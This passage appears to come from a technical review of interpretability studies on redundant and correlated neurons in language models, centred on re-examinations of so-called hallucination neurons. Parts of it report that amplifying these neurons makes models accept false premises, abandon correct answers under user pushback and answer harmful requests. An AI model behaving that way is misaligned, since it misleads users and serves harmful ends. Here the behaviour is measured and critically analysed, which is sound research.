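Cherilyn and Safaai tested whether overlapping inputs produce correlated neurons. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they took the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the loss and found the 256 residual stream coordinates, out of 4,096, that these neurons write to most strongly. They then selected the 10% of neurons in the next layer whose reading weights were most concentrated on those coordinates. Ablating the 256 coordinates changed the selected neurons' activations 1.94 times as much as those of random neurons, so the selected neurons depend on the shared input. But the correlation among them was only 1.06 times that of a matched random set on average, and 1.21 times in late layers.

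This is weak evidence that shared reading is a source of correlation. The test is coarse because two neurons can put most of their weight on the same 256 coordinates and still read different directions within them.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, studied a 125-million-parameter model with an unusual feed-forward design, in which one unit separated function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating that unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001, but removing the function-word direction from the layer's entire output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. Oskin concludes that training spreads each feature over many units. The ratio probably exaggerates how important the direction is, because a random direction in a space this large usually carries little of the variation. A direction with the same variance would have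 been a better control.

### Signals that persist across layers

The residual stream is a running sum, so whatever one layer writes remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Neurons ten layers apart can therefore read the same signal.

Dalvi and colleagues found this persistence by training classifiers on one layer of BERT at a time. For recognising parts of speech, 11 of the 13 layers each came within 1% of a classifier trained on all of them. No single layer came that close on the hardest task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They also found that about 95% of the groups formed at the stricter setting stayed within one layer or two adjacent layers. We would expect this of their units, because each coordinate of the stream passes to the next layer with only an addition and a rescaling. Feed-forward neurons aren't copied directly into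 the next layer like this, so the 95% figure may not apply to them.

In newer models, the direction of the stream changes least across deep blocks of layers, except those that include the final layer. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) found this by comparing the direction before and after each block, and also found that larger models have longer stretches with little change. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern on text. Since neurons receive a rescaled stream, those in different layers get nearly the same input when its direction is stable. They will correlate if their input vectors are also similar, which the paper's comparison doesn't measure. *Skip-It?* (2025) adds that a small change between two layers doesn't guarantee that they are strongly linked statistically, or that removing a layer will have little effect on the model's performance.

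*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that have overlapping effects. They are in six different layers between 2 and 14, and they all promote words that start with a vowel after the article *an*. Ablating any one of them does almost no damage, but ablating all six usually changes the prediction substantially. The median change, measured as KL divergence (which is zero when two probability distributions are identical), was 4.99. When the researchers kept the six, plus four neurons that rank among the most influential in their layers on more than 20% of prompts, and ablated the rest of the feed-forward neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053.

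All six neurons can respond to *an* because the stream contains the current token from the start. The search method linked neurons that had large estimated effects on the same predictions, without requiring their activations to correlate.

### Dropout, weight decay and excess width

Dalvi and colleagues attribute redundancy partly to over-parameterisation (a model having more parameters than it needs) and partly to training choices, but they didn't test either explanation. Simple calculations show whether some of these factors increase or reduce redundancy, but not by how much in a real model.

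Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the others to compensate. Suppose later layers need a signal of size 1, and dropout removes each activation half the time and doubles it otherwise. If one neuron supplies the signal, later layers receive either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. If *n* copies supply equal shares, the average is still 1, but the variance falls to 1/*n*. Training with dropout therefore favors having several neurons carry the same signal. Many developers of recent large models leave dropout out, so it can't be a general explanation for redundancy.

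Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared network weights during training. For a neuron whose response is proportional to its input, this penalty is the same whether the network uses one neuron or two copies that together produce the same effect. Two output weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one of 1, but each copy also needs its own input vector. The size of a neuron's effect is proportional to the length of its input vector times the length of its output vector, and the smallest sum of squared weights that produces an effect of size *c* is 2*c*. Two copies that each produce *c*/2 need at least *c* each, which also adds up to 2*c*.

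Weight decay discourages copies of the gated neurons in models such as Llama. If we treat the gate's output as proportional to its input for positive values, a neuron's effect scales with the product of the norms of its three weight vectors. An effect of size *c* then requires a penalty of at least 3*c*^(2/3), where the penalty is the sum of the squared norms. Splitting the effect equally between two copies raises this minimum by 26%.

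Having more neurons than input dimensions guarantees a different kind of redundancy. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons that take their input from a 4,096-dimensional stream. At most 4,096 of their gate vectors can be linearly independent, so before the nonlinear function is applied, the gate values of the other 10,240 or more neurons are exact weighted sums of the gate values of those 4,096. The nonlinear function makes these relationships inexact, but the neurons still compute from the same 4,096 numbers. No two neurons have to be similar, since random directions in a space this large typically have cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude. A neuron may therefore have no near-copy and still add little to what a few thousand others jointly provide.

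Spare width can also supply backup neurons. When Cherilyn and Safaai deleted half of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, favoring neurons that read the shared 256 coordinates for deletion did no more harm than ranking neurons by estimated effect on the loss alone. When they deleted 70%, the same preference nearly doubled the perplexity, from 629 to 1,221. This may be because the network can do without these neurons only while enough others remain.

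### Answer length and other nuisance variables

Neurons also correlate when they respond to the same property of the input, including properties the researcher isn't studying. If neurons A and B each correlate at 0.7 with the length of an answer and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other. If the model's false answers tend to be longer, both neurons will predict falsehood.

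The correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of length is

(*r*_AB − *r*_AL · *r*_BL) / √((1 − *r*_AL²)(1 − *r*_BL²)),

where L is the length. In this example it is zero. A researcher who compares only answers of similar length should find about the same thing. The nuisance variable has to be known and recorded, however. Topic, question format and the model's confidence could all play the same role.

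The analysis can also introduce a correlation through answer length. Suppose a researcher averages each neuron's score over all the tokens of an answer. A neuron that responds only to the first token then gets a lower average on a longer answer, because the same response is divided by more tokens. This happens to every such neuron, so their averages correlate even if their responses are independent.

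### Correlation from pooling two classes

A researcher who studies false answers usually records both true and false ones and calculates correlations over the whole collection. Pooling the two classes creates a correlation between any two neurons that distinguish them, even if the neurons have nothing else in common.

Suppose half of the answers are false. Within each class, A and B vary independently with a variance of 1, and both have an average that is *d* higher for false answers than for true ones. Relative to its overall average, each neuron is then at +*d*/2 or −*d*/2, depending on the class, plus its own noise. The class difference contributes *d*²/4 to the covariance between the neurons and to the variance of each, so

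*r* = (*d*²/4) / (1 + *d*²/4).

With *d* = 2, the pooled correlation is 0.5 even though the correlation within each class is zero. If the within-class correlation is ρ instead, the pooled correlation is (ρ + *d*²/4) / (1 + *d*²/4).

The two kinds of correlation affect a sparse probe differently. Suppose neurons A and B are independent within each class, and A correlates with the label at 0.71, as it does when *d* = 2. A lasso penalty of 0.3 then gives B a weight of zero only if B's own label correlation is below about 0.42. If B were instead a near-copy of A, correlating with it at 0.99, its weight would be zero at any label correlation up to about 0.70. Neurons that share only the class difference have independent noise, so using both cancels some of it and improves the prediction. A near-copy has almost the same noise, so adding it does not improve the prediction in this way. A high pooled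 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the probe could have swapped one neuron for the other.

Cavus and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.7 as a warning sign, and they calculated their correlations with both classes pooled. We can estimate how much pooling could matter by assuming that the scores are normally distributed and the classes equally large. Their probe's AUROC of 0.81 on the general-knowledge dataset TriviaQA then corresponds to a *d* of about 1.25. Two neurons that each separated the classes as well as the whole probe would have a pooled correlation of 0.28 from the class difference alone. They would need a within-class correlation of about 0.58 to reach 0.7, so pooling cannot be the main explanation for correlations that high.

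On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the AUROC was 0.97, which corresponds to a *d* of about 2.75. The class difference alone would then give a correlation of up to 0.65, and a within-class correlation of 0.13 would raise it to 0.7. Most single neurons will separate the classes less well than the whole probe, so the correlations from the class difference alone are upper limits. Still, Cavus and colleagues discarded questions with mixed results, which probably widened the gap between the classes. They don't report within-class correlations, but a researcher could calculate them from the existing data by subtracting each neuron's class average from its values and correlating what is left.

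### Scores with a common denominator

In 1897, the statistician Karl Pearson pointed out that two ratios can correlate merely because they have the same denominator. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be independent positive quantities. Whenever *z* is unusually large, *x*/*z* and *y*/*z* are both small. On a logarithmic scale the correlation between the ratios is exactly

σ_z² / √((σ_x² + σ_z²)(σ_y² + σ_z²)),

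where the σs are the standard deviations of the logarithms. If all three quantities vary equally, the ratios correlate at 0.5.

On any given token, the CETT scores of all neurons in a layer share the same denominator, the size of the layer's output. Two neurons with unrelated activations could therefore have correlated CETT scores. This is an inference from the formula, and Cavus and colleagues don't report testing it.

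The effect may be small, because a single neuron's contribution probably varies more, relative to its average, than the output of a layer with thousands of neurons. If the numerators' logarithms have three times the standard deviation of the denominator's logarithm, the correlation is only 0.1. Averaging over an answer could increase it, because that would remove much of the variation in individual neurons but not the effect of a layer output that is large throughout the answer. If the correlations fall sharply when recalculated from the numerators alone, the common denominator was producing much of the apparent redundancy.

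The denominator of the CETT score can also affect detection. If a layer's output is larger on average when the model answers falsely, every neuron in that layer will have a lower score for false answers unless its numerator grows too. Many neurons would then appear to carry a signal that comes from the size of the whole layer's output.

### A widespread signal in medical language models

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, measured how widely neurons share a signal about false answers. They gave each of four models about 21,000 medical questions from four datasets. Three of the models were medically adapted (BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B), and the fourth was the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, they trained an L2-penalised probe on each layer's activations around the start of the answer and reported the best layer.

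The best probes had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86. Vankadaru and colleagues then ranked neurons by how well each one separated true from false answers, and compared top-ranked sets of different sizes with random sets from the same layer. The top-ranked sets did better mainly when they had fewer than about 50 neurons. By about 300 neurons, random sets did equally well. Random sets of 500 came within 0.01 AUROC of the best probe and did better than all 11,008 or 14,336 neurons in the layer, probably because a probe with that many inputs fits more noise.

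A random set of neurons can recover a signal well even if none of them are near-copies. Suppose each neuron is the sum of a common signal and independent noise, and any two neurons correlate at only 0.05. The common signal then accounts for 0.05*k* / (0.05*k* + 0.95) of the variance in the sum of *k* neurons, which is 34% for 10 neurons, 72% for 50 and 94% for 300. A few hundred neurons are enough to recover the signal almost completely, whichever ones the researcher picks.

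Other results from the study agree with this. An L1-penalised probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, about 15% to 27% of the layer, while Cavus and colleagues' sparse probes kept at most ten across a whole model. Ranking neurons by CETT instead of activation gave almost the same AUROC, but the two top-50 lists barely overlapped (Jaccard similarity of 0.04 or less). The direction of greatest variance accounted for 48% to 77% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, and by itself had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79.

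It is less certain what that common signal represents, because the four datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Meditron gave false answers to 74% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical board exams, but to only 5% of those in the automatically generated part of PubMedQA. A probe could get a high score on the pooled questions just by recognising which dataset each question came from. The counts Vankadaru and colleagues give are enough to calculate the AUROC of a score based only on the dataset.

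| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset identity alone | Probe within MedMCQA | Probe within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, dataset identity alone does nearly as well as the best probe. Within each of the two exam datasets, MedMCQA and MedQA, dataset identity can't help, and these models' probes are not far above chance. Their random sets of neurons may have succeeded because most neurons respond to the format of a question, not because most carry information about falsehood. Llama's probe, however, reaches an AUROC of 0.86 within MedMCQA, so its activations do contain a signal beyond dataset identity. Finding out how many neurons share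 that signal would require comparing selected and random sets again within a single dataset.

Vankadaru and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons affect the answers. On held-out questions, they changed the activations of the neurons with the highest CETT scores and, for comparison, those of random neurons. The output shifted by 0.012 on their measure for the selected neurons and by 0.008 for the random ones. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger interventions didn't reliably change how often the models were correct. Steering along the direction of greatest variance, or along the average difference between false and correct answers, did not give reliable control either.

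None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering after correction for multiple tests. Several of the PubMedQA tests had fewer than 50 false answers, so they could easily have missed a real effect. But the exam datasets had many more and also showed no advantage. The selected neurons may be proxies, or other neurons may have compensated for the change.

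## Testing whether selected neurons are unique: the hallucination-neuron case

In December 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny fraction of a language model's neurons can predict when the model will hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. They also reported that amplifying these neurons makes the model more willing to go along with false premises and harmful requests. These two claims concern detection and causal effect. Their name for the neurons, "H-Neurons", suggests a third claim, unique localization, which they did not test. Several groups re-examined the neurons in 2026 and found different levels of support for the three claims.

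### How Gao and colleagues selected the neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model for each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. This filter removed questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens in each response that contained the answer, such as a name.

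For every neuron, they averaged the CETT score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens, so each response gave the probe two examples. Only the answer tokens of a false response got the label 1. The answer tokens of true responses and all the other tokens got 0. (The formula displayed in the paper gives the 1 to true responses instead. The text around it contradicts this, and so does the definition of the probe's output as the probability of hallucination, so the formula is probably a misprint. If the code followed it, the selected neurons would be the ones that are active on true answers.)

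Gao and colleagues included the other tokens to exclude neurons that respond to ordinary sentence structure. But a linear probe can fit these labels by combining two neurons, neither of which responds specifically to false answers. Suppose an "answer neuron" is active on every answer token and a "truth neuron" only on the answer tokens of true responses. The answer neuron minus the truth neuron then equals the label. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, so they would discard the truth neuron and keep the answer neuron, which does not distinguish true answers from false ones. They tested their probes on answer tokens alone, so some of the selected neurons must make this distinction, but not all of them need to.

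They chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. They included the TriviaQA score to exclude neurons that the model needs for general purposes. If suppressing the final set does little harm on TriviaQA, this is therefore partly because they used that score to choose the set.

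### Detection in six models

Gao and colleagues compared each probe with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They trained all the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on TriviaQA, BioASQ, NQ-Open (open-domain web questions), and a set of questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. The test sets contained equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

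| Model | Selected neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA: selected / random | BioASQ: selected / random | Invented things: selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
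| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, including those on NQ-Open. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where they did worse than both random neurons and guessing. Gao and colleagues still describe the advantage as consistent across all models and settings. Apart from the Llama case, the results are good evidence that the selected neurons can help detect hallucinations, especially since the test sampled only one answer per question and so included many questions that the model answers inconsistently.

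The comparison with random neurons provides almost no evidence about whether the selected neurons are unique. In Gemma-3-4B, the selected set contains about 35 of 348,160 neurons. If each of them had 100 near-copies elsewhere in the model, the near-copies would make up about 1% of all neurons, and a random set of 35 would contain none of them about 70% of the time. Random sets would therefore do much worse than the selected set whether or not the selected neurons had near-copies.

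An informal, unreviewed replication, *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, reports figures close to the originals, with 38 selected neurons and 76.5% accuracy on 780 separate test examples. It also dismisses the neuron with the strongest effect in the probe as an artifact of the L1 penalty.

Gao and colleagues also applied their probes, unchanged, to the base versions of the models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The probes still separated true from false answers, which supports the researchers' view that the signal dates from pre-training. Any near-copies of the selected neurons could also date from pre-training, so this result doesn't help decide whether the selected set is unique.

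### What happened when they scaled the neurons

To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3 as the model answered. They measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a question's false premise, adopting false information from the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right", and answering harmful requests.

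Compliance generally rose with the factor. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, a total rise of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points over the whole range. Some curves dipped along the way. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, the tendency to give up correct answers rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model's internal state outside its normal range.

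The hallucination-neuron paper describes no run in which random neurons were scaled in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the selected neurons and how much from disturbing the model at all. The researchers also selected the neurons because they predict false answers to trivia questions, but report how scaling them affects compliance. They connect the two by hypothesizing that a model hallucinates because it favors giving an answer over saying that it has none. This is plausible, but a direct test would measure whether scaling changes the rate of false answers to ordinary questions.

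Nguyen, in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, confirms the effect on compliance in Gemma 3 4B but reports flaws in the standard ways of measuring it. The accompanying results page attributes the effect to a mix of the model following the prompt's content and its answers drifting in format, rather than to the neurons simply controlling obedience.

### Detection in the re-examination

Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They fitted separate probes to TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, fixed the penalty in advance and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, positive or negative. This left 9, 8 and 4 neurons respectively in Gemma, and 4, 7 and 2 in MedGemma. The Gemma probes had AUROCs of 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. The MedGemma probes scored slightly lower on all three.

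Cavus and colleagues state that these results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but their TriviaQA comparison uses gaps with different scales and baselines. Their gap of 0.311 is the difference between an AUROC and the chance level of 0.5, whereas the original gap of 0.149 is the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons. They also attribute the original figures to a different model family, but those figures match the Gemma-3-4B row in Gao and colleagues' results.

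A fairer comparison uses balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false answers) for probes trained on TriviaQA in both studies. Cavus and colleagues' probe scored 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open, compared with 77%, 71% and 71% in the original study. The test examples differ, so these scores can't be used to rank the probes, but detection replicated at about the original level with fewer neurons.

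Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics to the selected neurons. Three of the diagnostics need only recordings from one dataset, and the table gives their results for Gemma.

| Dataset | Selected neurons | With a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | Mean bootstrap Jaccard similarity | Also among the top neurons of an L2 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
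| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

The TriviaQA row comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons. The suppression experiment used the nine neurons from the main run, so for TriviaQA these three diagnostics did not test exactly the same neurons whose causal effect was measured.

### Correlated partners

For each selected neuron, Cavus and colleagues looked for the unselected neuron most strongly correlated with it, positively or negatively. They considered uniqueness doubtful if more than about 30% of the selected neurons had a partner with a correlation above 0.7. In Gemma, 19 of 22 did, and the strongest correlation for each of the 22 ranged from 0.61 to 0.97.

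Chance alone would not produce correlations this large, even in a search through 348,160 neurons. With normally distributed scores, the highest chance correlation would be about 0.15 with 1,000 examples and about 0.45 with 100. Most of the partners are therefore real, although some of the correlation may come from pooling true and false answers.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the L1 penalty overwhelmingly selects neurons from correlated clusters. That conclusion depends on how often unselected neurons also have correlated partners, which they don't report. If 86% of all neurons have one, we would expect about 19 of 22 randomly selected neurons to have one too. The missing figure matters less for whether the selected neurons are unique, since a neuron with a good substitute isn't unique, however common substitutes are.

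The larger difficulty is that a neuron correlated at 0.7 with a selected neuron can't necessarily substitute for it. Suppose the selected neuron correlates with the label at 0.5. A partner that correlates with that neuron at 0.7 could have any label correlation from −0.27 to 0.97. If the two neurons correlate at 0.97, the top of the range that Cavus and colleagues found, the partner's label correlation must lie between about 0.29 and 0.69. So the closest partners must carry some of the signal, but partners near the 0.7 threshold may carry none. Removing the selected neurons, refitting the probe and checking how far the AUROC falls would settle the matter, but Cavus and colleagues don't report this test.

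### Stability under resampling

To bootstrap a dataset, a researcher draws examples from it at random, with repeats allowed, until the resample is as large as the original. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples and includes others more than once. Cavus and colleagues fitted the probe to five resamples of each dataset and measured how much the selected sets of neurons overlapped. They treat an average Jaccard similarity below 0.7 as a warning sign, and the average was below 0.7 for all three datasets.

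If every resample selected as many neurons as the original fit, a similarity of 0.47 would mean that two sets of ten typically share about six neurons. On BioASQ, two sets of eight would share six or seven, and on NQ-Open, two sets of four would share two or three. The threshold is stricter for small sets. A one-neuron difference gives a similarity of 0.82 between sets of ten, which passes, but 0.6 between sets of four, which fails.

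Low stability can have causes other than redundancy. When the signal is weak, many neurons are close to the threshold for selection, and small changes in the data decide which ones are selected. This may apply to NQ-Open, where the probe had an AUROC of only 0.63. High stability doesn't rule out redundancy either. In the noisy version of the two-neuron example, with 1,000 examples from the proxy network, nearly every resample would select A and drop B. The Jaccard similarity would be close to 1, although B predicts the label almost as well. The same may be true of BioASQ, which had the most stable selection even though all eight of its neurons had partners with correlations above 0.7.

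### Sparse and dense rankings

Cavus and colleagues also fitted a probe with an L2 penalty, ranked its neurons by the size of their weights, and took the same number of top neurons as the L1 probe had selected. Only three of the 22 neurons from the L1 probes were in these lists.

Redundancy can produce this disagreement. Suppose ten neurons are exact copies that each correlate with the label at 0.80, and an unrelated neuron correlates with it at 0.10. With an L1 penalty of 0.3, the probe needs only one of the copies and gives the weak neuron no weight. With an L2 penalty of 0.1, it splits the weight equally among the copies. Each copy gets about 0.079, while the weak neuron gets 0.091 and ranks first. A dense ranking can therefore put the strongest signal below a much weaker one because more neurons carry the strong signal.

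If all neurons were uncorrelated and had the same scale, the two penalties would rank the selected neurons in the same order. Disagreement is therefore evidence of correlation, but not necessarily of near-copies. When neurons outnumber examples by a hundred to one or more, many moderate correlations can also make the penalties disagree. There is also no particular reason to set the threshold at 50% overlap, as Cavus and colleagues do, and they describe their thresholds as empirical guidelines rather than principled limits.

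### Suppressing the selected neurons

In the fourth diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues intervened on the selected neurons by multiplying their activations by 0, 1 or 2, then measured the share of correct answers on 500 held-out questions. They repeated this with five random seeds. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons from the same layers.

On TriviaQA, Gemma answered 49.6% of the questions correctly without an intervention and 47.2% with the nine neurons suppressed. On BioASQ, suppressing seven neurons in MedGemma lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues report that both drops are statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026) and conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones.

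The significance tests don't support the second half of that conclusion. McNemar's test compares how many answers changed from right to wrong between two conditions with how many changed from wrong to right. Cavus and colleagues used it to compare suppressing the selected neurons with no intervention, but not with suppressing random neurons. Suppressing random neurons lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 1.4 points, to 48.2%, compared with a fall of 2.4 points for the selected neurons. The difference of one percentage point is five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, to 50.4%, which is twice as large as the change from suppressing the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues report no measure of spread for the random-neuron results, so readers can't tell from the published results whether either difference is more than noise.

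Even the comparison with no intervention is less secure than its p-value suggests. A fall of 2.4 points on 500 questions is a net loss of 12 correct answers, which gives p < 0.001 only if almost every answer that changed went from right to wrong. If the test instead pooled the five seeds into 2,500 pairs, that p-value is easier to reach, but repeated runs on the same questions aren't independent evidence.

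The direction of the effect is also odd, because if the neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. One possible explanation is that Cavus and colleagues count refusals as incorrect. If the neurons promote compliance, as Gao and colleagues think, suppressing them could make the model refuse more often, which would lower the measured accuracy. We can't check this because Cavus and colleagues don't report refusals separately. This explanation also doesn't account for why doubling the activations lowered accuracy too, to 49.0% on TriviaQA and 46.7% on BioASQ. Alternatively, any change to these neurons may slightly damage the model, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they can't exclude. Or the effects of different neurons may partly cancel, because the set mixes positive and negative weights but the intervention scales all the neurons the same way.

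### Overlap across datasets and models

The last diagnostic compares the sets of neurons selected using different datasets and models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets share four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open share none. Gemma's TriviaQA set and MedGemma's BioASQ set share three neurons. One of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, is also among the four shared by Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets.

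Cavus and colleagues calculate that four shared neurons would occur by chance with a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁷, assuming each probe selects its neurons at random from all 348,160. A set of ten neurons and a set of four would then share 0.0001 neurons on average, so even one shared neuron would be highly significant. But an L1 probe on raw CETT scores tends to select neurons whose scores vary more, and this alone could make the same few recur across datasets. A fairer test would draw random neurons with a similar spread of scores.

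The experiments on transfer between datasets are more informative about uniqueness. The probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.72 on NQ-Open, while the probe trained on NQ-Open had 0.70 in the same comparison (and 0.63 in the main run). The two probes selected only one neuron in common. A largely different set of neurons therefore did at least as well on NQ-Open as the set selected on it, which is direct evidence that the selected neurons are not uniquely able to detect hallucinations. This does not show that such sets are equivalent in general, since on BioASQ the NQ-Open probe reached 0.81 and the BioASQ probe 0.97.

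Tests on larger sets of neurons give similar evidence. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranked neurons one at a time by how much their average contribution differed between true and false answers. Near-copies get nearly the same score, so choosing one does not count against choosing another, as it does under an L1 penalty. The researchers selected neurons on one collection of factual statements, then trained probes on them for TriviaQA and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these probes did about as well as probes on the residual stream with the same number of inputs. Random sets of neurons were also competitive when the sets were large, and selection helped mainly when they were very small.

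Vankadaru and colleagues found the same pattern in medical models, where selected neurons largely lost their advantage over random ones above about 50 neurons. This fits with Gao and colleagues' results for Gemma-3-4B, in which 35 selected neurons clearly beat 35 random ones. The L1 probe finds a set of neurons that predicts well for its size. Randomly chosen neurons can make the same prediction, but it takes more of them.

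### Six domains and a null result

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tests whether hallucination neurons selected in one domain also work in others. Vaddi and Vaddi used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and six tasks: TriviaQA, identifying the holding in a legal case, judging the sentiment of financial news, school science questions, moral judgments, and spotting vulnerabilities in code. They trained an L1-penalised probe on each task and tested it on all six.

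Probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, with a drop in every model. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains have different hallucination neurons. But they transferred whole probes, including the weights, and don't report how many neurons the domains share. A probe can fail on a new task because the relevant neurons differ, because the same neurons need different weights, or because it learned something about its original task other than hallucination.

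There are signs of the last of these. The best transfer was between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to shared reasoning. These are also the only two tasks in which the model chooses from four or five written options, so the probes may have been using the format. Some transfers were far worse than chance. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgments. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons have opposite roles in the two domains. A simpler explanation is that both tasks have only two possible answers. If a model's mistakes on code are mostly yes answers, a probe can do well by detecting a yes. On moral judgments the mistakes may be mostly no answers, and the same probe would then be wrong most of the time.

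This makes the result compatible with the successful transfers Cavus and colleagues found. Their three datasets all contain open-ended factual questions, so a probe that relies partly on format or answer type would lose much less performance when transferred between them.

Vaddi and Vaddi also refitted each probe with five random seeds and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467 between the selected sets. They take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect real signal rather than a particular initialization. But Tibshirani's uniqueness theorem implies that the starting point should almost never affect which neurons an L1 probe selects. If changing the seed replaces about a third of the neurons, either the seed also changed the training examples or the penalty, or the software stopped before it reached the best fit. In the first case, the test resembles Cavus and colleagues' bootstrap,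 and the similarity happens to be nearly the same as their figure for TriviaQA.

The prompt also had a large effect on the number of neurons selected. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked the models to reason step by step, the number selected for TriviaQA fell from 131 to 55 in one model and rose from 71 to 171 in another. The average AUROC on the training task changed little, from 0.783 to 0.806.

The causal test scaled the selected neurons in three models by factors from 0 to 3, using 200 held-out questions per domain. Setting the neurons to zero raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them lowered it by 0.06. Neither change was significant, and scaling random neurons also had almost no effect. With 3,600 questions in total, 0.19 points is about seven answers. This null result is more convincing than one from a single small dataset, although averages over six tasks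 could hide opposite effects in different domains.

A null result doesn't make the neurons mere proxies, because other neurons may have sustained the behaviour, as in the backup network.

### Which claims survive

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result, so a disagreement between them is not necessarily a failed replication.

| | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi |
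|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a hallucination in training | Ten wrong answers out of ten, no refusals | Ten wrong answers out of ten, refusals included | An answer that differs from the benchmark's |
| Neuron's score | Its contribution divided by the layer's output | The same | Its activation times the length of its output vector, without the division |
| Penalty strength | Chosen for accuracy and for low harm under suppression | Fixed | Chosen for AUROC |
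| Neurons kept | Positive weights | All non-zero weights | All non-zero weights |
| Outcome of the intervention | Compliance | Correct answers | Wrong answers |

Cavus and colleagues suggest that their causal effects are smaller than the original ones partly because they labelled responses more strictly. But both studies used the same ten-out-of-ten rule, and Cavus and colleagues were more lenient about refusals. A more likely reason is that the studies measured different outcomes. A model's willingness to accept a false premise might change a lot without affecting whether it knows a particular fact. Vaddi and Vaddi's labels are the furthest from the usual meaning of hallucination, because a model that calls a neutral news item positive has made an error without inventing anything.

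Every group could detect false answers from a small number of neurons, at least on the kind of question the probe was trained on. The evidence for a causal effect varies by behaviour. For compliance, there is a fairly regular trend in six models and an informal replication in one of them, but the original study describes no control with random neurons. For factual accuracy, the reported results show either no effect or one too small to distinguish from that of random neurons.

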